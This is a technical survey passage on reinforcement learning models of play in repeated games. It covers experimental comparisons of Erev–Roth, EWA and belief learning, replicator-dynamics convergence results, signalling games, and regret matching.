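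The Sarin–Vahid rule's small lead, with an average score of 0.92, comes from Malcolm and Lieberman's game, where it scored 0.52 and the one-parameter model scored 2.27. Without that game, the one-parameter model would lead with an average of 0.88 to the Sarin–Vahid rule's 0.95. The one-parameter model also did better in all five Suppes–Atkinson games. Sarin and Vahid ran round-by-round tests on two experiments, and the data rejected the two models about equally often. Five other ways of drawing the initial assessments gave the Sarin–Vahid rule scores between 0.71 and 0.91, so its average did not depend on a lucky choice.

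The best single value of *w* was 0.01, which makes players very stubborn. A player who assesses A at 3 and B at 2 switches only after A has paid nothing 41 times in a row. Despite these long runs, averaging over many simulated players with different starting points can still produce choice proportions as smooth as those from random choice.

No single learning speed suits every game, either. With a separate *w* for each game, the score fell to 0.43, but the fitted values ranged from 0.004 to 0.98. The best value for O'Neill's game was 0.98, which means that a player judges a strategy almost entirely by its latest payoff. The error for that game fell from 1.69 to 0.29.

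### Asking players what they expect

Researchers testing belief learning usually have to guess what people believe. If fictitious play predicts badly, the reason may be that people don't respond to their beliefs, or that their beliefs don't follow how often the opponent has chosen each action.

To separate these, Nyarko and Schotter had participants play the Green and Red game 60 times and, before each choice, write down the probability that the opponent would play each colour. A scoring rule paid them more for more accurate forecasts and made honest reporting their best strategy. One group of 28 kept the same opponent throughout, and another 28 got a new one every round. Nyarko and Schotter then used an exponential choice rule to predict each person's choices from that person's stated beliefs.

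They scored every model person by person and round by round, counting a choice of Red as 1 and Green as 0. A forecast of 0.5 in every round would score 0.25 on choices. The table also gives the error in predicting changes from one round to the next, and lower numbers are better on both measures.

| Model | Same opponent: choices | Same opponent: changes | New opponents: choices | New opponents: changes |
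|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.255 | 0.121 | 0.219 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.477 | 0.170 | 0.344 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.206 | 0.436 | 0.182 | 0.320 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.512 | 0.198 | 0.354 |
| Erev–Roth model | 0.247 | 0.527 | 0.235 | 0.370 |

For players with a fixed opponent, the Erev–Roth model predicted choices barely better than a coin toss. Its forecasts changed very little from round to round, while many participants switched colours repeatedly. Participants' stated beliefs shifted as abruptly as their choices, and the choices tended to follow the beliefs. On both measures, stated beliefs predicted choices better than the Erev–Roth model did for 20 of these 28 players, and better than EWA did for 22.

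Individual players differed widely behind these averages. Stated beliefs predicted one player's choices perfectly and several others' hardly better than chance. Asking for beliefs does not seem to have changed how people played, since a third group of 26 who were not asked behaved much the same.

This is strong evidence that people respond to expectations about their opponents, but it is not yet a rival theory of learning. Unlike the other models in the table, the stated-belief model uses a report from the player just before every choice, so it cannot predict play in a new experiment without an explanation of where the beliefs come from. A player might also decide on Red first and then report a belief that justifies it, which would produce the same data.

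The results explain why earlier tests had counted against belief learning. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, Mookherjee and Sopher had people play games with four or six strategies per player. The average payoffs that players had received from each action best explained their choices, and there was little evidence that they chose best replies to the frequencies of their opponent's past actions. Nyarko and Schotter's participants had beliefs that weighted frequencies could not reproduce, so a test based on frequencies would have underestimated how much they used their beliefs.

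### Playing against the models

People and learning rules are easier to tell apart when they play each other. Shachat and Swarthout tested computers that followed EWA as well as Erev–Roth computers, which adjusted too weakly to gain from people's habits. Two people played each other for 23 rounds, and then each unknowingly played a computer. One game was zero-sum, with an equilibrium in which both players choose Left two thirds of the time. In the other, each player chose between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble that paid 2 or nothing, depending on the opponent's choice.

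When people played each other, how often one player chose Left was unrelated to how often the other did. When people played the computers, the two frequencies were related in four of the six combinations of game, role and rule. The more a person departed from equilibrium, the more the computer moved towards its best reply, and this relationship was almost linear. Even when one participant always played safe, the computer running the Erev–Roth model gave the best reply only about 70% of the time.

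In two of the six cases, people earned significantly more than the computers in the same role. EWA's choice rule explains one of these cases. When two actions have paid about equally well, exponential choice picks each about half the time. The equilibrium of the zero-sum game plays one action two thirds of the time, so EWA adjusted from one half instead of two thirds and often fell short of the frequency that would have protected it from exploitation.

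People respond more strongly, as Fox's experiment had shown. In a separate 2004 experiment, Shachat and Swarthout had people play the zero-sum game against computers with fixed choice probabilities. When those probabilities differed from two thirds by more than 15%, play began to converge on the best reply, and many participants ended up choosing it every time.

### Why choices often cannot identify the rule

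Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed known learning rules, then applied four statistical methods that researchers had used to identify people's rules. All four had difficulty identifying which rule had produced the data. Camerer, Ho and Chong read the evidence more favourably, and cite Salmon among the studies showing that EWA would usually recover a simpler rule if people followed one, given enough data and a suitable game.

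Matching pennies shows one source of the difficulty. If a player wins 1 point with A, she knows that B would have won nothing. Reinforcement adds 1 to A and nothing to B, and so does a rule that counts forgone payoffs in full. The two rules differ only after a loss with A, when reinforcement changes nothing and the other rule adds 1 to B.

An experimenter sees only which action the player took, not how likely she was to take it. If one learning rule gives action A a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.60, the experimenter needs around 400 choices to distinguish the rules reliably, and the probabilities change as the player learns. Shachat and Swarthout add that the opponent is learning too, so each player's hidden state depends on the other's. Computer opponents that follow known rules remove that part of the problem.

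A second difficulty is that researchers often fit one set of parameters to everybody's choices. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that when people actually differ, this can strongly bias the comparison in favour of reinforcement over belief learning.

A reinforcement model can predict better than a belief-learning model even when nobody learns, because accumulated payoffs also reflect each player's habits. Suppose two people repeatedly choose between actions A and B, which both always pay 1. Out of habit, one plays A in 80% of rounds and the other in 20%. After twenty rounds, the first has earned about 16 points from A and 4 from B, so a reinforcement rule correctly gives her a 0.8 probability of playing A. The second person's totals are reversed, and the rule correctly gives 0.2. A belief-learning model gives both people 0.5 because the two actions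 pay the same.

The same bias pushes down estimates of δ in hybrid models. The low values of δ in games with mixed equilibria may therefore partly reflect differences between people. Nyarko and Schotter examined each player separately, and the Erev–Roth model came last. The bias should matter less for Erev and Roth's own comparison, because they simulated whole experiments from the start without feeding each person's past choices into the model. Wilcox found that allowing parameters to vary between people greatly reduces the bias, even if the assumed pattern of variation is wrong.

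Another problem is that most studies assume people value money in proportion to its amount, which Xie (2019) questions in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*. Suppose satisfaction grows with the square root of a payoff, and a player who receives 1 sees that she could have had 4. If she counts the forgone payoff in full, the two reinforcements are 1 and 2. A researcher who measures payoffs in money would explain them with a weight δ of 0.5 on the forgone payoff, because half of 4 is 2. The typical EWA estimate of δ could therefore come from a player who weighs received and forgone payoffs equally.

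Testing a model on a different task offers some protection against these problems. In *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008) had the same people make 100 choices in each of three tasks without opponents. They compared two rules with exponential choice: the Erev–Roth update with forgetting, and a rule that, like Sarin and Vahid's, moved only the chosen option's value towards its latest payoff. The rule with forgetting fitted each task better. But it generalised poorly when they used a person's parameters from one task to predict that person's choices in another, and its parameters were less consistent from task to task, so some of its good fit evidently came from flexibility.

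Fudenberg and Levine left most of this literature out of their 2009 survey, *Learning and Equilibrium*, citing Salmon's and Wilcox's findings and a lack of space.

### Sampling from memory

Prediction competitions avoid some of these disputes because entrants must commit to a model before they see the data used to test it. In 2010 Erev, Eyal Ert and Roth ran one for market-entry games. In each round, four players decided separately whether to enter a risky market, where the payoff fell as more of them entered, or to stay out. They then saw both the payoff they received and the one they had forgone. The organisers drew the games at random, published the results for one set and ranked the submitted models on a second set.

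The best of the organisers' own models, I-SAW (inertia, sampling and weighting), had no propensities. In I-SAW, a player often repeats her last choice, especially if recent results have not surprised her. When she reconsiders, she recalls a few past rounds and averages what each option paid in them. She combines each option's average in this sample with its average over all rounds, then picks the option with the higher result. The winning entry, by Chen and colleagues, was a version of I-SAW in which players sampled only from the last six rounds.

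Small samples change how a player treats rare events. One of Yechiam and Busemeyer's tasks offered a sure 10 points or a gamble that paid 20 nine times in ten and otherwise lost about 90. The gamble pays only 9 points on average. A player who recalls five of its outcomes at random will recall no loss 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). She then expects 20 and takes the gamble. If she recalls one loss, she expects −2 and takes the sure payoff. If she relies only on such samples, she will therefore choose the worse option in most rounds, however much experience she has. The basic model, with the smallest payoff subtracted, would learn to prefer the sure 10.

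Erev's later work moved toward sampling models. His early models stored experience as one number per strategy and added randomness when the player chose. In a sampling model, the player remembers individual experiences, and the randomness comes from which ones she recalls. Forgone payoffs are also easy to include, because a remembered round can contain the results of every option.

### Cooperation and recent comparisons

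Shachat and Swarthout note that standard learning models do poorly in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players can both gain by cooperating even though each does better in a single round by defecting. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder obtained better results in 2024 with a model that limits what people learn. In their data, people played a prisoner's dilemma with one partner for an uncertain number of rounds and then changed partners. The model assumes that people learn only whether to cooperate in the first round with a new partner, based on their payoffs from each first move in earlier matches. In later rounds, a player's choice depends only on what happened in the previous round.

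This simple model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as both models with more parameters and machine-learning algorithms that were harder to interpret. Reinforcement can therefore still predict well when the modeller applies it to a suitable decision. A rule that reinforced cooperation and defection after each round would leave out the main reason to cooperate, which is the partner's later response.

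EWA has remained the usual economic benchmark, including in work that compares people with language models. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) uses the self-tuning version as its standard for human-like play. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), an AI system called AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs that describe how players behave in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The paper compares these programs with Nash equilibrium, a neural network and an extended EWA, but not with a plain reinforcement rule. The extended EWA keeps a separate set of attractions for each possible history of the last two rounds, 81 in all because each round has nine possible outcomes. This lets a player learn how a particular opponent reacts.

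*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) includes plain reinforcement as the simplest of several rivals to a model in which players infer how many steps ahead their opponents think. The reinforcement model has only a learning rate and a choice parameter, and it learns from the player's own payoffs without representing the opponent. It differs from the basic Erev–Roth model because it moves values towards the latest payoff and uses exponential choice. Reinforcement is now a baseline in such comparisons, simpler than the hybrids and no longer the leading candidate for how people learn in games.

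## Where play ends up when every player learns this way

A person who follows the basic model alone and faces fixed odds eventually settles on the better option. In a game, the odds keep changing because the opponents are learning too. Economists and mathematicians have fully worked out where play ends up when every player follows the model only for a few small classes of games. They usually replace the random sequence of choices with a smooth average path, and much of the difficulty is in showing when that replacement is valid.

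### From a single round to a differential equation

Let u_k be the payoff that strategy *k* earns on average against the opponents' current probabilities, and let ū be the player's average payoff over all her strategies, each weighted by its probability. For simplicity, suppose that a strategy pays exactly its average. By the update given earlier, playing *k* moves its probability the fraction u_k/(S + u_k) of the way to 1, and playing another strategy *j* shrinks it by the fraction u_j/(S + u_j). Once the propensity sum S is large compared with one payoff, these fractions are close to u_k/S and u_j/S. Weighting each case by its probability gives

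expected change in p_k ≈ [p_k(1 − p_k)u_k − p_k·Σp_j·u_j] / S = p_k(u_k − ū) / S,

where the sum runs over the strategies other than *k*. A strategy therefore gains probability, on average, when it pays more than the player's average.

The error in this formula is on the order of 1/S². Suppose strategy U always pays 2 and D always pays 1. If both propensities are 5, the formula gives an expected rise of 0.025 in the probability of U, while the true value is 0.019. If both are 50, the formula gives 0.00250 and the true value is 0.00243.

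Without the division by S, the right-hand side is the replicator dynamics,

dp_k/dτ = p_k(u_k − ū),

where τ is time. Biologists use this equation for a population in which p_k is the share of animals that follow strategy *k* and payoffs are numbers of offspring. Cross's version of the Bush–Mosteller rule leads to the same equation even more directly, because its expected change is exactly αp_k(u_k − ū). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* credits Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin (1997) with the theorem that connects the two, which holds as the learning rate α goes to zero.

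The basic model needs no such assumption about α, because its step, 1/S, shrinks as S grows. After *t* rounds, S is roughly *t* times the average payoff, so the sum of the steps grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*, or roughly in proportion to the logarithm of *t*. Rounds 100 to 1,000 therefore move the players about as far along the smooth path as rounds 1,000 to 10,000.

### Players who learn at different speeds

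The replicator dynamics put all players on the same clock, but in the basic model each player has her own propensity sum. Replacing S with *t* times the player's average payoff turns the expected change into

(1/t) · p_k(u_k − ū) / ū.

This is the adjusted replicator dynamics, which the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed. The speed of adjustment depends on a strategy's advantage as a proportion of the player's average payoff. An advantage of 1 point moves a player who averages 2 points a round five times as fast as one who averages 10.

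Dividing by a positive number does not change the equation's resting points. It can change the path to them, because one player now moves faster than the other, and it can change which of them are stable. A resting point is linearly unstable if small displacements from it in some direction grow exponentially at first. Hopkins and Posch proved that in two-player games a point is linearly unstable under the adjusted equation exactly when it is under the standard one. With three or more players, a point can be linearly unstable under one equation but not the other.

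### The trouble with corners

The replicator dynamics multiply a strategy's advantage by its current probability, so a strategy with probability zero stays at zero. Every combination of pure strategies is therefore a resting point, including combinations in which a player would do better by switching strategies.

Hopkins and Posch show how misleading this can be with a simple game. Each of two players earns 2 from U and 1 from D, whatever the other does. If *x* and *y* are their probabilities of playing U, the equations are dx/dτ = x(1 − x) and dy/dτ = y(1 − y). If both probabilities start strictly between 0 and 1, play moves to the corner where both players choose U. The other three corners are also resting points, but play moves away from them if a player who was choosing D has even a small chance of playing U.

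Arthur's growing-sum rule has these same equations, but play under it can end at a wrong corner. Under that rule, the propensities sum to *Ct* before round *t*. Suppose *C* is 1/2 and a player starts out equally likely to choose U and D. If she has played D in each of the first *n* rounds, her probability of playing U next is 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)], which is 1/2 at first, then 1/6, then 1/12. These probabilities have a finite sum, so she may never play U. Multiplying her chances of playing D in each round shows that about 30% of such players choose D forever, so about half of all pairs include at least one player who does.

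Martin Posch proved in 1997 that play in this game can end at a wrong corner whenever *C* is below 1, but that this cannot happen in any 2×2 game if *C* exceeds every payoff. In the basic model, the player is certain to return to U. The differential equation is not enough to tell which of the two rules can lead to a wrong corner.

Earlier proofs did not account for this problem. They include the single-player arguments described above and a 2001 argument by Jean-François Laslier, Richard Topol and Bernard Walliser, who claimed that Pemantle's theorem rules out convergence to points that are not Nash equilibria when reinforcement learners play 2×2 games. But the theorem requires random shocks in every direction, and these vanish at a corner.

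### What cannot be a resting place

Hopkins and Posch repaired the argument for games with any finite number of players and strategies. They assume that all initial propensities are positive and that payoffs, which may be random, stay between two positive limits. The basic model then has zero probability of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, or to a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the adjusted replicator dynamics.

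The two parts need different proofs. For an unstable Nash equilibrium, the unstable directions involve only strategies that the players still use. Random variation continues in those directions, and a 1998 theorem by Odile Brandière requires it only there.

If the point is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy that has zero probability there pays more than the ones in use. The player still chooses that strategy infinitely often during learning, so its propensity grows without limit. While play stays near the point, the reciprocal of the strategy's probability eventually falls on average. A positive quantity that falls on average cannot tend to infinity, so the strategy's probability cannot go to zero and play cannot converge to the point.

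This theorem identifies points to which play cannot converge, but it doesn't show that play converges at all. Hopkins and Posch could prove convergence for one class of games, partnership games, in which both players always receive the same payoff. Suppose each player chooses A or B, and each earns 4 if their choices match and 2 if they differ. This game has three equilibria, in which both play A, both play B, or each chooses A or B with equal probability. The expected payoff never falls along the smooth path, so play cannot cycle forever and must approach a resting point. The random equilibrium cannot be that point because it is linearly unstable, so with probability one the players end up coordinating on A or on B.

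The proof also covers games that become partnership games when one multiplies a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adds a constant to all her payoffs against a given choice by her opponent. It leaves out only exceptional cases, such as games with infinitely many equilibria.

### Constant-sum games: circling or settling

Most experiments that favoured the Erev–Roth model used games of pure conflict, where Alan Beggs's theorems in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* apply. When all players use the model, it eliminates every iteratively dominated strategy, meaning any strategy that can be ruled out as inferior, either at once or after ruling out others. In a two-person constant-sum game, average payoffs converge to the game's value, the amount that Row can secure on average by mixing well. If the game has only one equilibrium, the players' probabilities of choosing each strategy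 also converge to it when it is pure, or when it is mixed and each player has two strategies.

If the game from the opening section gives each player points equal to her percentage chance of winning, Row earns 69, 5, 13 or 33 points and Column earns the rest of the 100. Row's average payoff then converges to 26.3 points, her probability of playing A converges to 5/21, and Column's probability of playing A converges to 1/3.

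Under the standard replicator dynamics, play would instead circle the equilibrium in closed loops, because each player's best choice changes as the other adapts. At any moment, the player earning less than the value of the game moves closer to the equilibrium mixture, on a suitable measure of distance, while the other moves away at the same rate.

Under the adjusted equation, lower payoffs bring larger steps, so the approach outweighs the retreat. The mathematics is short. Let *v* be the value to Row, *u* her current expected payoff and *C* the constant sum. With r* and c* as the equilibrium probabilities, the quantity

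L = v·Σr*_k·ln r_k + (C − v)·Σc*_j·ln c_j

is highest at the equilibrium. On the adjusted path it rises at the rate C(u − v)² / [u(C − u)], which is never negative. It stops rising only when Row's payoff equals the value, and in a 2×2 game play cannot keep her payoff there unless it is at equilibrium. The loops become an inward spiral.

The spiral is very slow. Near the equilibrium of this game, one full turn takes 16.4 units of the equation's time, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. By the end of a turn, the total number of rounds played is therefore about 13 million times what it was at the start. Beggs's theorem is correct about the limit, but a 500-round experiment covers only a small part of the first turn, which supports Roth and Erev's preference for the intermediate term.

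Hopkins and Posch had hoped to extend the result to every 2×2 game whose only equilibrium is mixed, but in 2003 they left the question open for the basic model. Such a game becomes zero-sum after the same kinds of rescaling that define the wider class of partnership games. Suppose Row receives 50 extra points whenever Column plays A. This changes neither how her own strategies compare nor the standard replicator dynamics. But her average payoff now rises when Column plays A, so she learns more slowly then, and the spiral changes shape.

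### Experimentation and fictitious play

Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that reinforcement learning with experimentation follows the replicator dynamics with a disturbance added. Hopkins showed the same for stochastic fictitious play, in which a player forms beliefs and then chooses partly at random.

A player with *K* strategies who shares the fraction ε of each reinforcement among those she did not play has the expected change

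{p_k(u_k − ū) + ε[(ū − p_k·u_k)/(K − 1) − p_k·u_k]} / S.

The first term is the replicator term. The second moves probability away from strategies that bring in more than their share of the player's earnings. For a fictitious player who uses exponential choice with sensitivity λ, the corresponding expression is

[λp_k(u_k − ū) − p_k(ln p_k − Σp_j·ln p_j)] / t.

Again the replicator term comes first, and the disturbance pushes choices towards equal probabilities. Much the same forces therefore act on players with beliefs and players without them.

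Hopkins proved that a mixed equilibrium that is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play is also locally stable under reinforcement with experimentation. The main difference he found was speed. The replicator term is multiplied by λ for the fictitious player and by 1/ū for the reinforcement learner, and λ must be large for fictitious play to settle near a Nash equilibrium. This makes the rules harder to tell apart in the laboratory, since data on where play settles may not distinguish them, and a researcher has to look at how play gets there.

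With experimentation, the long-run result for 2×2 games is also more general. According to Funai (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games*, Hopkins proved that play converges from any starting point in every 2×2 game with a unique mixed equilibrium. It converges to a point near the Nash equilibrium, and reaches the equilibrium itself only if that equilibrium gives every action a probability of one half. In the points game above, with ε at 0.05, Row ends up playing A 33% of the time and Column 31%, instead of 24% and 33%. Most of Hopkins's other results are local, meaning they apply only when play is already close to an equilibrium.

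Giving the players more information does not necessarily help. Funai studied a version in which a player also adds forgone payoffs to her propensities but still chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. If forgone payoffs count in full in the game where U always pays 2 and D always pays 1, U's propensity grows by 2 and D's by 1 in every round. The probability of U settles at 2/3, whereas in the basic model it goes to 1.

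Something similar happens in a partnership game that pays both players 2 for matching and 1 for differing. Funai proved that if forgone payoffs count for more than about 65% of received ones, both players end up choosing each strategy with equal probability and match only half the time. In the basic model, they would end up matching every time. Proportional choice works in the long run because a strategy earns nothing while it goes unplayed. Once forgone payoffs enter the totals, a modeller needs another choice rule, such as the exponential one, to get the same result.

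### Learning to signal

Signalling games are a harder test of the model because two players must change their habits together to succeed. The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in 1969 to ask how people could create a common language. In the urn version described earlier, the signals have no meaning at the start. The sender has an urn for each state, the receiver has one for each signal, and both win if the receiver's act fits the state.

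Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, solved the smallest case, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Let the sender's urn for state 1 hold *a* balls for signal A and *b* for signal B, and let the urn for state 2 hold *c* and *d*. If every urn starts with one ball of each colour, the receiver's urns always hold matching numbers, because a win adds the same pairing to both sides. The chance of success in the next round is then

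1/2 + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)].

The chance of success starts at 1/2. Suppose that in state 1 the sender happens to choose A and the receiver acts correctly. The counts become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the chance of success rises to 37/72, or 51.4%. The players have moved slightly towards using A for state 1 and B for state 2.

The game also has "babbling" equilibria, in which signals carry no information and the players succeed half the time. These are unstable because any imbalance between *ad* and *bc* tends to grow. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the success rate approaches 100%, and that the two perfect codes are equally likely to emerge.

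Corners were again the hardest part of the proof, because Pemantle's theorem does not apply there. Argiento and colleagues handled them by comparing the number of balls in one part of the system with Pólya's urn, in which the share of one colour never approaches 100%. The comparison depends on special features of the two-state game.

With three states and three signals, the players can get stuck. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both states 1 and 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver guesses between acts 1 and 2 after signal 1, and always chooses act 3 after the other signals. They succeed every time in state 3 and half the time in the other states, so they succeed in two rounds out of three overall. Argiento and colleagues saw outcomes like this in simulations, but convergence was so slow that they could not tell whether the players would eventually escape.

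In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Yilei Hu, Brian Skyrms and Pierre Tarrès allowed any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, and that partial codes of this kind have a positive probability of lasting for ever.

Their proof shows why the players may never find a better arrangement by chance. To give state 1 its own signal, the sender would have to try signal 3 in state 1, and the receiver would have to answer with act 1 in the same round. The probability of each move falls like 1/*t*, so the probability of both together falls like 1/*t*². These probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, so the two moves may never coincide, whereas a lone learner always returns to a neglected option.

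In general, a lasting code sorts states and signals into separate groups, each with only one state or only one signal. The success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. Five states in four groups would give 80%, the same efficiency as an imperfect code that Hu and colleagues use as an illustration. The theorem shows that partial codes can arise, but not how often.

The states must also be equally likely. If one of two states occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signal and always picks the act for that state succeeds in 90% of rounds. When Argiento and colleagues simulated games with unequally likely states, players sometimes settled on such behaviour even with only two signals.

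Letting players forget can help. In *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020) gave simulated players the harder task of agreeing on a signal for "not" as well as on names for states. At regular intervals, the researchers shrank all accumulated rewards by the same factor, so that new experience counted for more. This often freed players from poor codes. With eight states and two players, the success rate peaked at 93% on average, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Researchers still use the urn rule for such questions, for example in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025).

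### Larger games

Beggs's result on mixed equilibria covers only games with two strategies per player, and rock-paper-scissors shows why it is hard to extend. Suppose a win pays 3, a tie 2 and a loss 1, and both players have the same probabilities. Each then earns exactly 2 on average, the value of the game, whatever those probabilities are. The quantity *L* stops rising, but the probabilities keep moving. On the smooth path, the product of the three probabilities stays constant, so play circles the equilibrium forever. Payoffs can thus match Beggs's theorem exactly while strategies never settle. His theorems leave open whether randomly learning players could end up on such a circle, either in this game or in O'Neill's, which has four strategies per player.

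Averaging play over all rounds does not remove the difficulty. In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) proved that average play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium using every strategy. Their result covers continuous-time rules in which players keep a running total of what every action would have earned. In the Erev–Roth model, however, learning slows as rounds accumulate. Near the centre of this rock-paper-scissors game, the total number of rounds played grows by a factor of nearly three billion during each circuit. The average therefore mostly reflects the latest part of the latest circuit, so it keeps moving too.

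Games other than constant-sum and partnership games may have no stable equilibrium. Cason and colleagues note that in many games, players who follow any of a range of learning rules would not converge to the mixed equilibrium.

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) studies payoff conditions that guarantee that the replicator dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium. Results about the replicator equation do not automatically apply to the Erev–Roth model. Hopkins and Posch point out that the random process may fail to converge even if every smooth path leads to an equilibrium, unless some quantity rises along all the paths, as the common payoff does in partnership games.

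Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, asked whether players could stabilise mixed equilibria by making better use of past payoffs. They added a memory of earlier payoffs to the replicator dynamics and found games with isolated mixed equilibria that no rule in a broad class can stabilise. They could stabilise an approximate equilibrium in any game with smoothly varying payoffs, but only by dropping the requirement that every Nash equilibrium be a resting point. Experimentation involves the same trade-off in 2×2 games, where players converge reliably, but usually to a point slightly away from the Nash equilibrium.

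## From reinforcement to regret

Most convergence theorems for the Erev–Roth model assume that every player follows it. A player who knows nothing about how her opponents choose might prefer a guarantee about her own earnings. Game theorists often state such guarantees in terms of regret, which is how much more she would have earned by always playing one fixed strategy, had her opponents' choices stayed the same.

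Suppose Row plays ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 3 points for a win, 2 for a tie and 1 for a loss. Column plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. The table gives one possible record for Row and the probabilities of her next choice under two learning rules.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which Row played it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Points she earned from it | 8 | 4 | 6 |
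| Points from playing it in all ten rounds | 19 | 23 | 18 |
| Regret | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Next choice under the basic model | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Next choice under regret matching | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |

Row earned 18 points in total. Always playing paper would have earned her 23, so her regret for paper is 5 points, or 0.5 per round. A learning rule has the no-regret property if the player's average regret for every strategy falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever her opponents do. James Hannan proved in 1957 that such rules exist.

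The property is weaker than it may sound, because it compares the player only with fixed strategies. If Column alternates between rock and scissors, Row could win every round by alternating between paper and rock. But the best fixed strategy, rock, averages only 2.5 points, so a player who also averages 2.5 has no regret.

Even this modest standard requires randomness. An opponent who can predict Row's choice can beat it every time and hold her to 1 point per round. Whatever he plays, the three fixed strategies average 2 points per round, so at least one would have earned her 2 or more. Fictitious play fails because it has no randomness, except perhaps in breaking ties.

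### Choosing in proportion to regret

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced regret matching, whose simplest version closely resembles the basic model. Under both rules, a player scores each strategy and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to the scores. In the basic model, a strategy's score is its initial propensity plus everything the player has earned from it. In regret matching, the score is the strategy's regret, or zero if the regret is negative. If no strategy has positive regret, the player may choose however she likes.

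The two scores can rank strategies in opposite orders. In the table, paper has the lowest score under the basic model and the highest under regret matching. (The basic model's probabilities there leave out initial propensities.) Row earned only 4 points from paper because she played it only twice. Regret matching also counts what paper would have earned in the other eight rounds, so Row must know those payoffs.

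Regret matching works because its probabilities keep the regrets from growing at the same time. Suppose Row uses the probabilities in the last line of the table and Column plays scissors. Rock then earns 3 and paper earns 1, so Row's expected payoff is (1 × 3 + 5 × 1)/6, or 4/3. Her regret for rock rises by 5/3 on average, and her regret for paper falls by 1/3. Weighted by the regrets' current sizes of 1 and 5, these changes cancel. They would also cancel if Column played rock or paper.

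Because the weighted changes cancel, the sum of the squared positive regrets can grow on average only by the squares of the changes. In this game, a round changes the regrets for the two strategies that Row didn't play by at most 2 points each, so their squares add at most 8 to the sum. After *n* rounds, the expected sum is at most 8*n*, so her largest regret is on average no more than √(8*n*). After 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 283 points, or less than 0.03 per round.

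Average regret therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√*n*. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that no rule can guarantee a faster rate. Even if the opponents choose with fixed probabilities, chance makes average payoffs vary by about 1/√*n*.

### What a reversal costs the basic model

A single player who follows the basic model has no regret in the long run if she faces fixed odds, because she eventually settles on the better option. This is not guaranteed if the odds can change. Suppose A pays 1 and B pays 0 for *T* rounds, and then A pays 0 and B pays 1 for 10*T* rounds. The player starts with a propensity of 1 for each option.

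During the first phase, B's propensity stays at 1 and A's grows to about *T*. During the second, A's propensity stays at about *T*, and Row plays B with a probability of at most about q_B/*T*. Each round therefore multiplies B's expected propensity by at most about 1 + 1/*T*, which compounds over 10*T* rounds to a factor of at most about e¹⁰, or 22,000. If *T* is a million, Row earns about a million points in the first phase and at most about 22,000 on average in the second, whereas always playing B would have earned her ten million.

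The loss is already large for much smaller values of *T*. The next table follows the average path.

| *T* | Row's earnings | Earnings from always playing B | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 510 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 10,000 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 million | 10 million | 0.82 |

Regret matching handles the same reversal almost perfectly. Suppose Row starts with A and repeats her last choice whenever no regret is positive. By the end of the first phase she has earned *T* points, and always playing B would have earned nothing, so her regret for B is −*T*. It then rises by 1 each round and becomes positive after *T* + 1 rounds of the second phase. She switches to B, stays there, and earns 10*T* − 1 points in total.

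In the basic model, Row would take far longer to switch, because B's propensity catches up with A's only after about *T* ln *T* rounds of the second phase, or nearly 14 million if *T* is a million. An opponent could wait until B's propensity had grown much larger than A's, reverse the payoffs again, and repeat this in ever longer phases. Row's average regret would then keep returning to a high level instead of settling at zero.

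If an opponent decides which strategy scores, the example is a constant-sum game whose value to Row is half a point per round. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* proves that average payoffs converge to this value if both players use the basic model. Here only Row uses it, and she averages 0.09 points per round over the first 11 million rounds.

Experimentation and forgetting speed up recovery after a reversal, but constant experimentation causes lasting regret. With ε at 0.05, that regret would be about 0.023 per round in the earlier bandit with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5.

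### Correlated equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell's main theorem is that if every player uses a version of regret matching, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A version of the game of Chicken shows what correlated equilibrium adds to Nash equilibrium. These payoffs, with Row's first, come from an experiment that Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) describe in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*.

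| | Column is tough | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| Row is tough | 100, 100 | 600, 200 |
| Row yields | 200, 600 | 500, 500 |

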